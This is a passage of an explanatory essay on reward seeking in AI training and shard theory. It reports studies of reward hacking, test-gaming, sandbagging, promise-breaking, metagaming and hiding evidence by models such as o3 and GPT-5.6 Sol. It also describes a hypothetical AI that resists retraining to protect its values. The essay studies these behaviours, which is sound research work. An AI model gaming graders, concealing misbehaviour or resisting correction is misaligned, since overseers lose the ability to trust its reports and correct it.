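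This can outweigh what the model learns from the honest endings. Suppose a model considers cheating on 10% of problems and goes through with it half the time, so that it cheats on 5%. If training makes it consider cheating on 40% of problems but go through with it only a quarter of the time, it cheats on 10%. For a model that already considers cheating on 90% of problems, the same fall in follow-through would reduce cheating. The experimenters saw something like this when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot. In every model, though, removing the encouragement led to more cheating than keeping it.

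Turner called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces earlier computations, and said this view had led him to suggest the experiment. That credit seems fair, but several readers thought he claimed too much novelty, since alignment researchers had discussed models that score well for the wrong reasons long before 2022. One commenter granted that his account drops the idea, common on LessWrong, that training produces something that maximizes reward.

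Another reader pointed out a more important gap, which is that the written reasoning was part of the text the model learned to reproduce, so its reappearance isn't surprising. Turner's broader claim is about the computations inside the network that caused an answer, and an update can make the same text more likely through some other computation. Training a model on the answers alone would help separate the effect of learning the text from the effect of reinforcing the original computations, but nobody in the discussion had done this. The setup also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, because the thoughts about cheating came from a prompt that the training examples left out. The experimenters say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today.

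The experiment supports the reward essay's account of how training works, but it doesn't show what the resulting model wants. A model that has learned to think about workarounds may want its tests to pass, a high score, or neither. The same mechanism could also strengthen thoughts about reward, as Turner conceded that December.

### From cheating to other bad behavior

A model can learn to exploit a flaw in its grader without showing that it aims for reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model trained to explain decisions by naming the features that determine them. When the reward checked the explanations exactly, the model's score on new cases rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two training runs. When the reward checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, the model added unnecessary ones. One explanation names eight features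 when three are enough. The explanations didn't become unusually long, so the model had changed only what the reward didn't check. This could happen if training simply reinforced padded lists, or if the model had worked out the grader's weakness.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, links training on overt reward hacking to bad behavior in situations that the training didn't cover. In their 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues explain this spread by arguing that a model that learns shortcuts starts to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. It can then apply that strategy anywhere, they argue, including to tamper with tests and logs.

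That explanation suits Turner's critics, but a second is that a model that has cheated many times may come to see itself as the kind of AI that behaves badly, and act accordingly. Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to cheat, partly prevents the spread. It changes what the cheating implies about the model but leaves the reward unchanged, so its success slightly favors the second explanation. The evidence is weak because the permission also removes the conflict between what the developers want and what the grader rewards. Both sides can accept MacDiarmid's result that cheating can spread, and it doesn't favor either account of motive.

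In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported running two of MacDiarmid and colleagues' evaluations on versions of o3 from partway through its training and finding no misaligned behavior or reasoning. But o3 had rarely succeeded in hacking its rewards during that part of training, so it had little of the experience that MacDiarmid and colleagues were studying, and the two findings are compatible.

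### Cheating in a frontier model

Language models have continued to cheat as they have become more capable. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software through which a model takes actions. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

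METR ranked GPT-5.6 Sol without giving a percentage. It also estimated the model's abilities, and although it trusts none of the estimates, they show how much the cheating mattered. METR measures ability by how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. If METR excludes the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. The range is so wide because no data remain for several of the longest tasks needed for the estimate.

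GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior is specification gaming in Turner's sense, and it doesn't contradict his prediction about models that want the reward signal itself. It does count against the broader reading of the essay, which would predict little gaming. METR also found that the model concealed misbehavior, and OpenAI told METR of cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. A model might hide its cheating to keep its score, to avoid retraining, or because it has read about people who hide their cheating. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects the rate of cheating, so the rate doesn't measure only what the model wants.

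During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August 2026, METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Both an agent that wants a high score and one that only wants to finish its assigned task would be interested in the scorer.

### Reasoning about the grader

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how OpenAI's o3 reasoned about its grader as training progressed. They looked at the period before safety training, when the model was rewarded for solving problems. They were looking for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback and oversight that lie outside the task's scenario. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters don't have.

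The share of alignment test transcripts in which o3 remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI wasn't training it on tests of that kind. That share stayed at zero on tests of ability. Metagaming in general rose on both kinds of test, and o3 searched its surroundings for a grading program more often. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, since it also occurred on one test where the reasoning hardly changed in length.

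The effect on behavior was less clear. On a test in which o3 reported its own wishes for more power to a safety board, it reasoned more and more about oversight during training, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start. On a test that tempts o3 to falsify readings in a log, safety training then reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible programming task, it reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether o3 had learned to be honest about the logs for good reasons or had stopped writing down its other reasons.

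Even behavior that looks like scheming can come from trying to do well on a test. In a test for sandbagging, a model learns that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as losing abilities, and experimenters check whether it underperforms on purpose. Axel Højmark, a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, described a model with extra capabilities training that tended to reason about what the test was for and how to pass it. It often seemed to conclude that it was supposed to do badly, and so it did. Anyone who saw only the scores could have mistaken this for self-protection.

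*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests reward seeking by having a model pick a number. The prompt tells the model whether to output an odd or even number, but also contains a hint that the other kind will earn the reward. The same models that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied followed the hint over the instruction more often as training went on. They ignored the hint when the experimenters renamed the reward a "cost" or a "loss", and increasingly followed it when the name was "score" or "grade". The late version of o3 worked out a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, by reasoning alone.

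The experimenters then tried to discourage the behavior by telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to. They also told it that some percentage of responses would be checked, and later that a person would read its reasoning if it broke the instruction. The late version still followed the hint some of the time, and in some of those cases it seemed to reason that the threat of review was a bluff.

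This experiment is some of the best evidence that training for capabilities can make a model attend to reward in a general way, because the number has no other use and the model had been told what the user wanted. It supports the critics who use the weaker sense of reward seeking. But the model never had to choose between tampering with a signal and doing a real task, so it doesn't test Turner's narrower claim.

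Readers disagreed about whether the model wanted the reward for its own sake. One argued that an agent with a long-term plan would be foolish to reveal itself over something so trivial, so the model was probably close to wanting reward on the current episode. The post's author replied that the model had not yet had any safety training and had little reason to expect bad consequences from revealing itself, since developers don't usually retrain a model heavily for following a hint on a toy task. The model's reasoning didn't settle the matter either, because it included so many guesses about the test's real purpose that almost any interpretation would fit. The author concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

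### The grader against the user

A model's reasoning traces are a poor guide to its motives, because it can act on a belief without writing it down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues instead changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed.

The method uses documents that the researchers had a language model write, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one set, the automatic grader that scores code during training rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set the preferences are reversed. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set, about 9,200 documents per copy, and then give both copies ordinary programming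 tasks. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use list comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both parties would have the same rate in both copies, so its gap would be zero.

The documents need to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences. In early trials the researchers instilled only one party's preference at a time, which told them little because a model can infer what one party wants from what another wants. For example, one version of a model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, switched to list comprehensions after learning that European Union law preferred them, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive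 Beliefs*, the team's shorter account of the study, adds that documents about list comprehensions could also simply bring them to mind.

When the researchers put the preferences in the prompt, one model said that it should choose what the users wanted because the graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code that users would like. The researchers therefore left the preferences out of the prompt.

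They first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. When they set the grader against the user, the version trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this more to that version than to the method, because the original model already favored the grader and the training to please users had worked least well of the three.

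Next they applied the method to four versions of o3 from its training for capabilities. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each, covering three coding-style questions and every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to each of the other three grew between the early and late versions, while the influence of those three relative to one another changed comparatively little. The growth was strong on short Python tasks and on a test that involves a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other tests that the researchers examined closely. They investigated other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found none adequate.

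The promise test is about honesty instead of style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its programming task. In the documents for one copy of the model, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped.

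| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wants the task finished, rather than honesty, multiplies the odds that the model breaks its promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late version. The pattern also held on the test about falsified logs. Before it saw any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as the copy that learned that the grader rewards finishing. Most of the gap therefore comes from the other copy becoming far more honest when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. This makes the result more worrying for anyone who wants to use such tests to certify a model, because good behavior on the test may depend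 on who the model thinks is grading it.

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matches Redwood's impression that the training had a weaker effect on that model. A model can cheat out of habit without seeking a high score, and a model that seeks a high score can behave well when honest work earns one.

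Højmark and colleagues summarize reports from Anthropic that support the same conclusion. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its reward in training fell. The model was therefore probably using the representation to get reward, though it could also have been using it to work out its task.

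The July study is the strongest result so far for the critics. Christiano argued that training will favor systems that choose the actions they expect people to reward, and o3's behavior came to depend more on what it believed would be rewarded as training went on. The study also fits Turner's retraction, since o3 had learned what a grader was before its first reward and training then made it attend more to graders. But Højmark and colleagues define reward seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards, and say that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal.

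### More varied training

According to one argument, varied training makes reward seeking more likely because a habit of thinking about the grader helps on many tasks. *Physics of RL* (March 2026) works this out with a mathematical model, without training any networks. The paper sorts attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each kind has its own chance of success, which improves with practice on that task or similar ones. In the model, attempts that involve reasoning about reward become more common as long as they succeed more often than the others.

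A simplified version with invented numbers shows why task variety matters. Suppose the odds that a model reasons about reward start at 1 to 1,000, and that doing so at first earns 0.2 more reward than working on the task directly. This advantage shrinks by a tenth at every step as the model gets better at direct work. Over all of training it adds up to 2, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7, and leaves them below 1 to 100. Now suppose the model trains on five such tasks, where direct skill at one doesn't help with the others but the habit of reasoning about reward carries over completely. The total advantage is then 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and brings them to 22 to 1 in favor of reasoning about reward.

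In the post's fuller simulations, reward seeking could start out very rare and still win out if the training was varied enough. This depends on certain assumptions, chiefly that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as direct skill does. The post's author calls several other assumptions unrealistic, including that skill at direct work does nothing for a model that also reasons about reward. One commenter thought the post's model should account for how hard each skill is to learn, because reasoning about the grader may be useless without the ability to do the task. Another asked whether the post distinguishes an agent that seizes its reward signal from one that exploits a flawed reward function, and the author said it wasn't meant to.

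The post gives the critics a clearer prediction but no evidence. Its author proposes training small language models on tasks where the advantage of reasoning about reward is known, then measuring how well the habit of reasoning this way carries over. If training on more varied tasks didn't make the habit more common, that would count against the hypothesis.

### A test that would separate the motives

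None of these results meets the conditions Turner set in December 2025, which require a model both to give up the task for reward and to interfere with the reward signal. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time, above his 70% threshold, but it did so to finish the task. In the style tests, the code could work in either style, so the model did not have to give up the task. Claude's edits to its reward function were the kind of act Turner requires, but by his count they were far too rare.

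A better test would build Turner's choice into a task and use Højmark and colleagues' method to vary what the model believes. If the task were the program that sorts customer records, the model would have time either to write a working program, which nobody would score, or to put the highest possible number in the score file and deliver nothing. Researchers would train three copies of the model on documents about what happens next. In copy A's documents, the training algorithm reads the file as the reward, nobody notices edits, and the developers keep using the model. In copy B's, the file is a leftover that nothing reads. In copy C's, the training algorithm reads the file, but the developers delete the model immediately afterwards.

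| What drives the model | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting the task done | Writes the program | Writes the program | Writes the program |
| A habit of altering score files | Edits the file | Edits the file | Edits the file |
| Wanting the reward signal itself | Edits the file | Writes the program | Edits the file |
| Wanting influence after training | Edits the file | Writes the program | Writes the program |

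If the three copies edited the file 85%, 10% and 80% of the time, that would suggest a model that wants the signal itself. If the result held across varied tasks, it would come close to refuting Turner's first prediction. Rates of 85%, 10% and 12% would suggest a model that wants influence. A model that wants a high score only from an intact grader would write the program in all three copies, and so would a model that cares about the task. Researchers could tell these two apart with the style test, because only the model that wants a high score would follow the grader's preferences over the user's.

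The researchers would first have to try the test on models in which they had planted each of these motives, as Højmark and colleagues did with their test, and check that every copy had learned what its documents said. Even in the July study, models rarely recalled the planted facts in some settings. The documents should describe what the file does but never show an AI editing it, because the model might just copy the example. A model with several motives would give intermediate rates that match none of the rows.

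The test would still not show where a desire for reward came from. A model imitating the reward-chasing AIs in its pretraining text would edit the file in copies A and C, and so would a model that had learned to want reward through reinforcement learning alone. Turner's second prediction depends on which of these is the cause. To test it, researchers could repeat the experiment on a new model, pretrained from scratch on text that contained nothing about AI.

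## What shard theory claims

Shard theory is Turner and Pope's account of what trained agents come to value, which they developed first for people. In the reward essay, Turner had argued mainly about what such agents do not come to value. He and Pope published the essay *The Shard Theory of Human Values* in September 2022, and CHAI, the Berkeley center that Turner had joined as a postdoctoral researcher, published a short summary under the same title that year. In the summary's example, a person sees a friend smile, which triggers reward in the brain. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a friendship shard, which influences their decisions in situations that involve friends.

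### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. The first is that most of the cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and planning, starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything from scratch. The second is that the cortex learns largely by self-supervised prediction, which means guessing the next sensory input and correcting the errors, much as a language model learns by guessing the next word. The third is that the brain also does reinforcement learning, using simple reward circuits specified by genes.

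Genes do give a newborn some behavior, such as the brainstem reflexes mentioned in Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022). Pope told Filan in a 2023 interview that the genome also sets the starting structure of the cortex, though he thinks it contains little information about behavior. His main evidence for the theory's assumptions about the brain is how closely AI systems have come to resemble it. He says that both get most of their ability from learning to predict, and that a little reinforcement learning points this ability in useful directions. The resemblance makes the assumptions plausible, but it doesn't show how blank the cortex is at birth, since a brain with a good deal built in could also learn by prediction.

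Suppose a baby waving its arms happens to get a juice pouch into its mouth. The sugar triggers a reward circuit, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led to the reward, including moving an arm towards a visible pouch. At first this produces something like a reflex to reach for a pouch in front of the baby. If the baby later turns round by chance, sees a pouch behind it and reaches for it, the reward strengthens the turning as well as the reaching. Udell describes a similar chain in which a baby cries until a lollipop comes close enough to grab, which makes both the crying and the grabbing more likely.

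Meanwhile, the baby has been learning through prediction that pouches still exist when they are out of sight, and that they usually come from the kitchen. Its decisions about juice begin to draw on these concepts, and it can go looking for a pouch it hasn't seen that day. Pope and Turner use the term "juice shard" for all the influences that past juice rewards have built. The shard is about juice because the baby was seeing and thinking about juice when the rewards came. The baby had no concept of reward, so, as with Turner's early trash robot, credit assignment had no thoughts about reward to strengthen.

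Udell thinks the brain's credit assignment must be crude. He suggests that it might strengthen every computation that was running in the 30 seconds before a reward and wasn't running before that. This rule would also strengthen accidental computations, such as one that made a baby's foot twitch before it drank juice. But a twitch comes before juice no more often than it comes before anything else, so the baby ends up with at most a tic. Anything that regularly comes before juice, such as the pouch, its bright color or the adult who opens it, gains a lasting influence on the baby's behavior. Udell therefore predicts that a young learner will pick up many stand-ins for reward at once, while a rival account predicts that it will end up with one of them at random.

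### How shards bid

Once the baby can plan, several shards may influence the same decision. Pope and Turner call this bidding, though a simple shard has no plans of its own. When the juice shard becomes active, it affects the baby's thinking in ways that have made juice-getting plans more likely in the past. For example, it might bring up a memory of the taste if doing so has led to juice before. It doesn't bring up thoughts that have never led to juice, even if they would work well.

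Pope and Turner give no formula for combining bids, but a simple one shows how context could matter. Suppose the baby can reach for a juice pouch or crawl to an adult, and turns the bids for the two plans into probabilities as the trash robot did with its scores. A shard for adult company bids 1 for crawling. When the pouch is in view, the juice shard bids 2 for reaching, and the baby reaches for the juice 73% of the time. When the pouch is in an open bag, just as easy to get but out of sight, the juice shard bids only 0.5, and the baby reaches for it 38% of the time. An agent that maximized fixed utilities for juice and company, and knew what was in the bag, would make the same choice both times.

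According to Udell, some shards in adults are sophisticated enough that it helps to think of them as negotiating. He imagines a student who turns down a top law school for fear that it would make them more selfish. This is puzzling if the student has a fixed utility function, because the money from a legal career would help with almost any goal and a school shouldn't change what a maximizer values. Udell's explanation is that the student's other shards block a plan that would give the selfish one years of reinforcement. Similarly, a drinker may alternate between binges and carefully avoiding the bar. The shards that oppose drinking can keep the drinker away from alcohol, but once a drink is in sight, the drinking shard becomes active and wins.

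Udell regards shards as the form a utility function takes in a brain too small to rank every possible world. If the shards bargained perfectly, the person would behave roughly as if maximizing a blend of everything the shards favor.

Pope and Turner's explanation of why people rarely wirehead works like the law school example. Suppose an adult with a job and children considers taking heroin. They can predict the pleasure, but also that the reward would strengthen drug-seeking and lead them to neglect their work and family. The shards that concern work and family bid against the plan. Nothing bids strongly for it, since a person who has never taken heroin has no heroin shard. Olds and Milner's rats had no way to predict what the current would do to them. A rat pushed the bar by accident, the current acted as a reward, and credit assignment strengthened the pushing. The theory can explain both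 the rats' behavior and most people's caution with one mechanism, which counts in its favor.

Udell also notes that the theory does not explain why people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any new reward or punishment. A crude rule in the older parts of the brain shouldn't improve like this. He suggests people might learn to choose which memories they rehearse, but admits that this is underexplained and that confusions of this kind might falsify the theory. According to *Shard Theory—is it true for humans?* (2024), the emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but the theory leaves out top-down influences on how the brain learns values.

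### What genes can specify

In July 2022, shortly before the reward essay, Turner argued that if the brain learns its concepts, genes will have trouble attaching values to them. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees, and plan to write a utility function that counts the trees in the AI's model of the world. That model doesn't exist until the AI is trained, and nobody can predict how the network will represent a tree, so the engineers can't write code in advance to find that representation. Genes face the same problem with a concept such as death. To build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear, they would have to specify in advance where each brain will represent death, and even the areas that process language vary from person to person.

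By the same reasoning, Turner concluded that genes can't directly detect that someone is thinking about their family, seeking power or facing a sunk cost. They can detect signals that arrive at a predictable place, such as those from the retina, so they could build a simple detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. A parent's love for a child would then have to be learned from simple rewards like this one, and shard theory is an attempt to describe how.

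Steven Byrnes, whose own theory of the brain gives genes a larger role in steering what people learn, more or less agrees about these limits. Commenting on a summary of shard theory by the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC), he used disgust as an example. The facial expression and the feeling are innate, but people learn the idea of disgust, which varies between cultures, and many of the things that disgust them. So hearing someone say they are going to lick their armpit can set off the innate reaction. He added that a hardwired system in the brainstem probably responds directly to tastes and smells.

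Turner considered one way around the problem. Brains might develop so regularly that the concept of a person always ends up in the same place relative to, say, the areas that recognize shapes. He argued that this can't be why blind people care about others, because the brains of people who are blind from birth are laid out very differently. He put the chance that evolution had found some other workaround at under 4%. He raised this estimate to 8% after a conversation with the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, lowered it to 3% in August 2022, and raised it to 30% in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a training method that can confine what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. If engineers can control roughly where a network learns something, genes might be able to do the same in a brain.

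Shard theory could still be true after this change, since a brain with some built-in values could acquire many others through reinforcement. But Turner had used the argument to rule out the alternative that genes directly specify many human values and biases. He now thinks there is a substantial chance that genes directly specify at least some of these.

### From people to AI

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects twelve posts, including the reward essay (fifth) and the essay on human values (sixth). Most of the posts are about AI, but Pope and Turner wanted the name "shard theory" to refer only to the account of human values, not to what they inferred about AI from it. Readers used the name for both, and Turner accepted that there was a second project, which studies how values form in deep learning.

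Shard theory might describe neural networks well even if people inherit many of their values, because networks start out with less built in than babies do. It might also be right about people and wrong about networks, which have different rewards and learn by different rules.

Turner later said that calling it a theory may have been a mistake, because it didn't yet make precise predictions. He did offer an informal one about an agent that learns to solve mazes in which the exit is always somewhere in the right half and is perhaps red. He expected the agent to go right when nothing red was in sight and to head for red squares when it saw them, doing both competently, rather than to pursue one goal everywhere. He and others went on to study networks that solve mazes.

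Pope bases alignment on people because he wants AI to acquire values by the same process that people do. He told Filan to imagine reproducing a classical painting. A photograph would copy every pixel more accurately than a second painter could. But if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint turned out to matter, the second painter would have reproduced some of that without knowing it mattered, and the photograph would have captured none of it. Nobody has a complete list of what matters in human values, so Pope would rather copy the process.

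Some of the human values Pope wants to copy would be hard to write into a reward function. For example, when people think about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they first imagine firefighters rescuing her. An explosion that threw her body clear would also get her out, but it doesn't occur to them. Pope counts this tendency to come up with decent plans as part of human values, along with the ability to compare plans and prefer one.

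Filan objected that a good camera is much easier to get than a painter's skill, and that engineers usually decide what properties they want in a product and then design it to have them. Pope replied that no such method exists for minds. He doubts that anyone can give an AI an arbitrary goal, and noted that GPT-4's goal isn't to minimize its prediction errors, even though developers trained it to do that. His answer is fair as long as deep learning is the only method that works. But the painting analogy assumes that the second painter works much like the first. A network has no body or childhood, and nobody knows how much of either it would need.

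### Teaching an AI to want diamonds

The most concrete version of the AI project is Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), which describes how simple training methods might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the question of what people want from the future. His scenario counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, as long as it values diamonds. He isn't trying to build an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible, and later added that he thinks such a pure maximizer would be extremely hard to get.

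Training begins with a large pretrained model that already has a concept of a diamond. The model learns to imitate people moving around, some of whom go towards diamonds because they want them. Trainers then apply a policy-gradient algorithm and reward the model for approaching diamonds. Since the model already has the concept, Turner expects the simplest change to the network to be one that makes it approach when it recognizes a diamond.

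The network might instead learn to approach anything shiny. To prevent this, trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the AI for approaching those. Suppose the AI's score for approaching something is the sum of two weights, one that applies if the thing is a diamond and one that applies if it is shiny, and both start at 0. As in the example of the trash robot, a reward of 1 for approaching a diamond raises both to 0.5. The AI next meets the shiny white object, which it has a 62% chance of approaching. If it does and gets a reward of −1, the shiny weight falls to about 0.12, while the diamond weight stays at 0.5.

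Turner thinks training can work despite some mistakes. If trainers accidentally reward one in every twenty approaches to a shiny object, the average reward for approaching one is −0.9 instead of −1, and training still favors diamonds. He considers timing more important. An AI that wanted shiny things and understood its training could avoid sapphires just to stop the trainers from changing it, so Turner wants the diamond shard to form before the AI is capable of this, while the penalties still change what it tends to do.

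Trainers offer the AI gambles so that it doesn't settle for a few diamonds. It can take two diamonds for certain or a 50% chance of five, which is 2.5 on average, and the trainers reward the gamble and penalize the safe choice. Turner notes that this might also make the AI care more about reward. The tasks, such as mazes and chess, then get harder, and each ends near a diamond. The AI also acquires shards for power, games, human approval and reward, but diamonds are present at every reward, so Turner expects the diamond shard to become the strongest.

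Eventually the AI would learn to predict its own behavior. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when they are near a bag. Until they know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they can walk past the bag without eating. The AI would also realize that more training could make it care less about diamonds, and it would try to prevent this because it would lead to fewer diamonds. It could test each update on a copy of itself and go back to an earlier version if its values had drifted. Finally, what Turner calls a values handshake would resolve the remaining conflicts among its shards and combine them into one consistent set of aims, with diamonds as the top priority.

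The plan relies on the AI avoiding rewards that would change what it wants, as Turner's blueberry agent does. If it does, trainers need to instill the right value only once, early in training, and can then leave the AI to protect it. But an AI that had learned to value shiny things would protect that value too, and would resist anyone who tried to correct the mistake.

Turner lists several open questions, including whether the diamond shard would form and whether it would survive changes in how the AI understands itself. For example, an AI that has thought of itself as a robot might discover that it is running on a server farm, and it is unclear what being near a diamond would then mean to it. He thinks researchers could study the early stages in existing models, and that these problems look easier than designing a reward that no superintelligence could exploit.

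Udell hopes for partial alignment, in which training gives an AI a few human values among many strange ones. He expects the corresponding shards to bargain for what people care about once the AI becomes more intelligent. Even a small share of what such an AI does could be worth a great deal. This depends on the human shards becoming sophisticated enough to bargain, since Udell also expects agentic shards to get around simpler ones that conflict with them.

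### Nine theses and the reward essay

In December 2022 Chan, who was not in Turner and Pope's group, set out what he saw as the theory's nine main theses. He had reservations about each.

| Thesis, in short | Relation to the reward essay |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents are well modeled as made of shards | Goes beyond it |
| 2. Shards mostly care about concepts in the agent's world model, not sensations or reward | Restates it on reward, goes beyond it on concepts |
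| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped | Goes beyond it |
| 4. The reward function is a poor model of what the agent optimizes | Restates it |
| 5. The more agentic shards will take control | Goes beyond it |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the order of experiences, and relatively little on the network's architecture | Goes beyond it, though the essay also stresses early experience |
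| 7. Trainers can reliably shape final values through the reward schedule | Goes beyond it: the essay recommends trying |
| 8. Alignment doesn't require treating goal misgeneralization, an agent's learning a goal other than the one it was trained on, as a separate problem | Goes beyond it, building on the claim that reward doesn't state a goal |
| 9. Shard theory describes human values well | Goes beyond it |

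Readers can accept the reward essay without believing in shards. Turner has said that its claim doesn't necessarily predict separate, context-dependent influences inside a policy network. A trained network might instead pursue a single unintended goal in every situation, like the agent in Mikulik's example that competently goes to red objects.

Shard theory depends only partly on the essay. An agent could be made of shards that bid for plans even if the strongest shard was about reward. The evidence that o3 attended more and more to its grader therefore threatens the fourth thesis but not the first. The same evidence is a greater threat to the theory's hopes for AI, because if the strongest shard in the diamond story were about reward, the AI would protect its reward, and the trainers would have locked in the wrong value.

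Turner never ruled out shards that value reward. In the discussion under LawrenceC's post, he put the chance that agents end up deciding mainly on the basis of reward, or something very close to it, at 2–5%, and the chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake at about 60%. He expected the reward shard to be weak, which in his view depends on its forming late.

Turner's later changes to "Reward is not the optimization target" also affect shard theory. The story about the baby assumes that credit assignment strengthens whatever came just before a reward. Turner no longer claims this for policy gradients in general, so researchers can't apply the story to neural networks without some adjustment. The essay also now covers only model-free methods. Since people plan with a model of the world, it no longer supports Pope and Turner's account of why people don't simply pursue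 reward.

The December 2025 retraction is the most serious for the diamond plan. Turner had expected the AI to value diamonds before it understood its training, but the AI in his plan starts as a large pretrained model, which may already know about reward. The model might still not realize that the rewards are training it, so the diamond shard could form first, but trainers would have to check that it had.

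## Objections to shard theory and the replies

Some readers of Pope and Turner's essay on human values complained that its ideas were already known, and others that they were wrong. A LessWrong user who assessed the essay in the Annual Review made both complaints, judging that most of its claims were true or nearly true, but that almost none of the true ones were original and the new ones were mostly confused. The reviewer's examples of confusion were the argument that genes can't reach learned concepts and the essay's "naive RL intuitions", meaning its assumptions about reinforcement learning.

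### Whether the ideas were new

The reviewer traced the true claims mainly to research on predictive processing, which treats the brain as constantly predicting its own input, and to models of the mind as a collection of parts. Other readers found closer matches. One LessWrong writer had published a series on such models, in which parts of the mind send competing bids to a mechanism that picks the winner partly by reinforcement learning. Some parts were "habitual" and mostly carried out strategies that had been rewarded before, with little planning. When the writer pointed out the similarity to shard theory, Chan agreed that the two had a lot in common and said he should have reviewed the series before writing his summary.

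Shard theory reminded another reader of the lamprey, a parasitic fish whose brain Stephan Guyenet describes in *The Hungry Brain*. Regions of the lamprey's brain bid for actions such as fleeing or building a nest, and the strength of each bid depends on what is nearby and the state of the animal's body. A structure called the striatum lets the strongest bid control the muscles. The reader took this as independent support for the theory. A third reader thought shards resembled "options", which Richard Sutton and two colleagues described in 1999. Options are learned sub-policies that string simple actions together, and a higher-level controller switches them on and off.

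The objection is right that the separate ideas were not new. Pope and Turner mostly added an account connecting them, in which reward forms the shards that bid for actions, prediction supplies the concepts their goals are built from, and the result explains why people don't wirehead. The lamprey account is about how a fish chooses among bids, whereas shard theory is mainly about how the bidders form. The series on the parts of the mind is a closer precedent because it also gave reinforcement learning a role in forming those parts.

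The reviewer also thought the new vocabulary did harm, because a student who searches for "shards" won't find the work on options, and a researcher who knows that work may not recognize it under the new name. In the reviewer's view, LessWrong gives people more credit for reinventing an idea than for pointing to existing research. But the reviewer acknowledged that the catchy name had brought the ideas to many alignment researchers and led some people at AI companies to think about the mathematical structure of human values.

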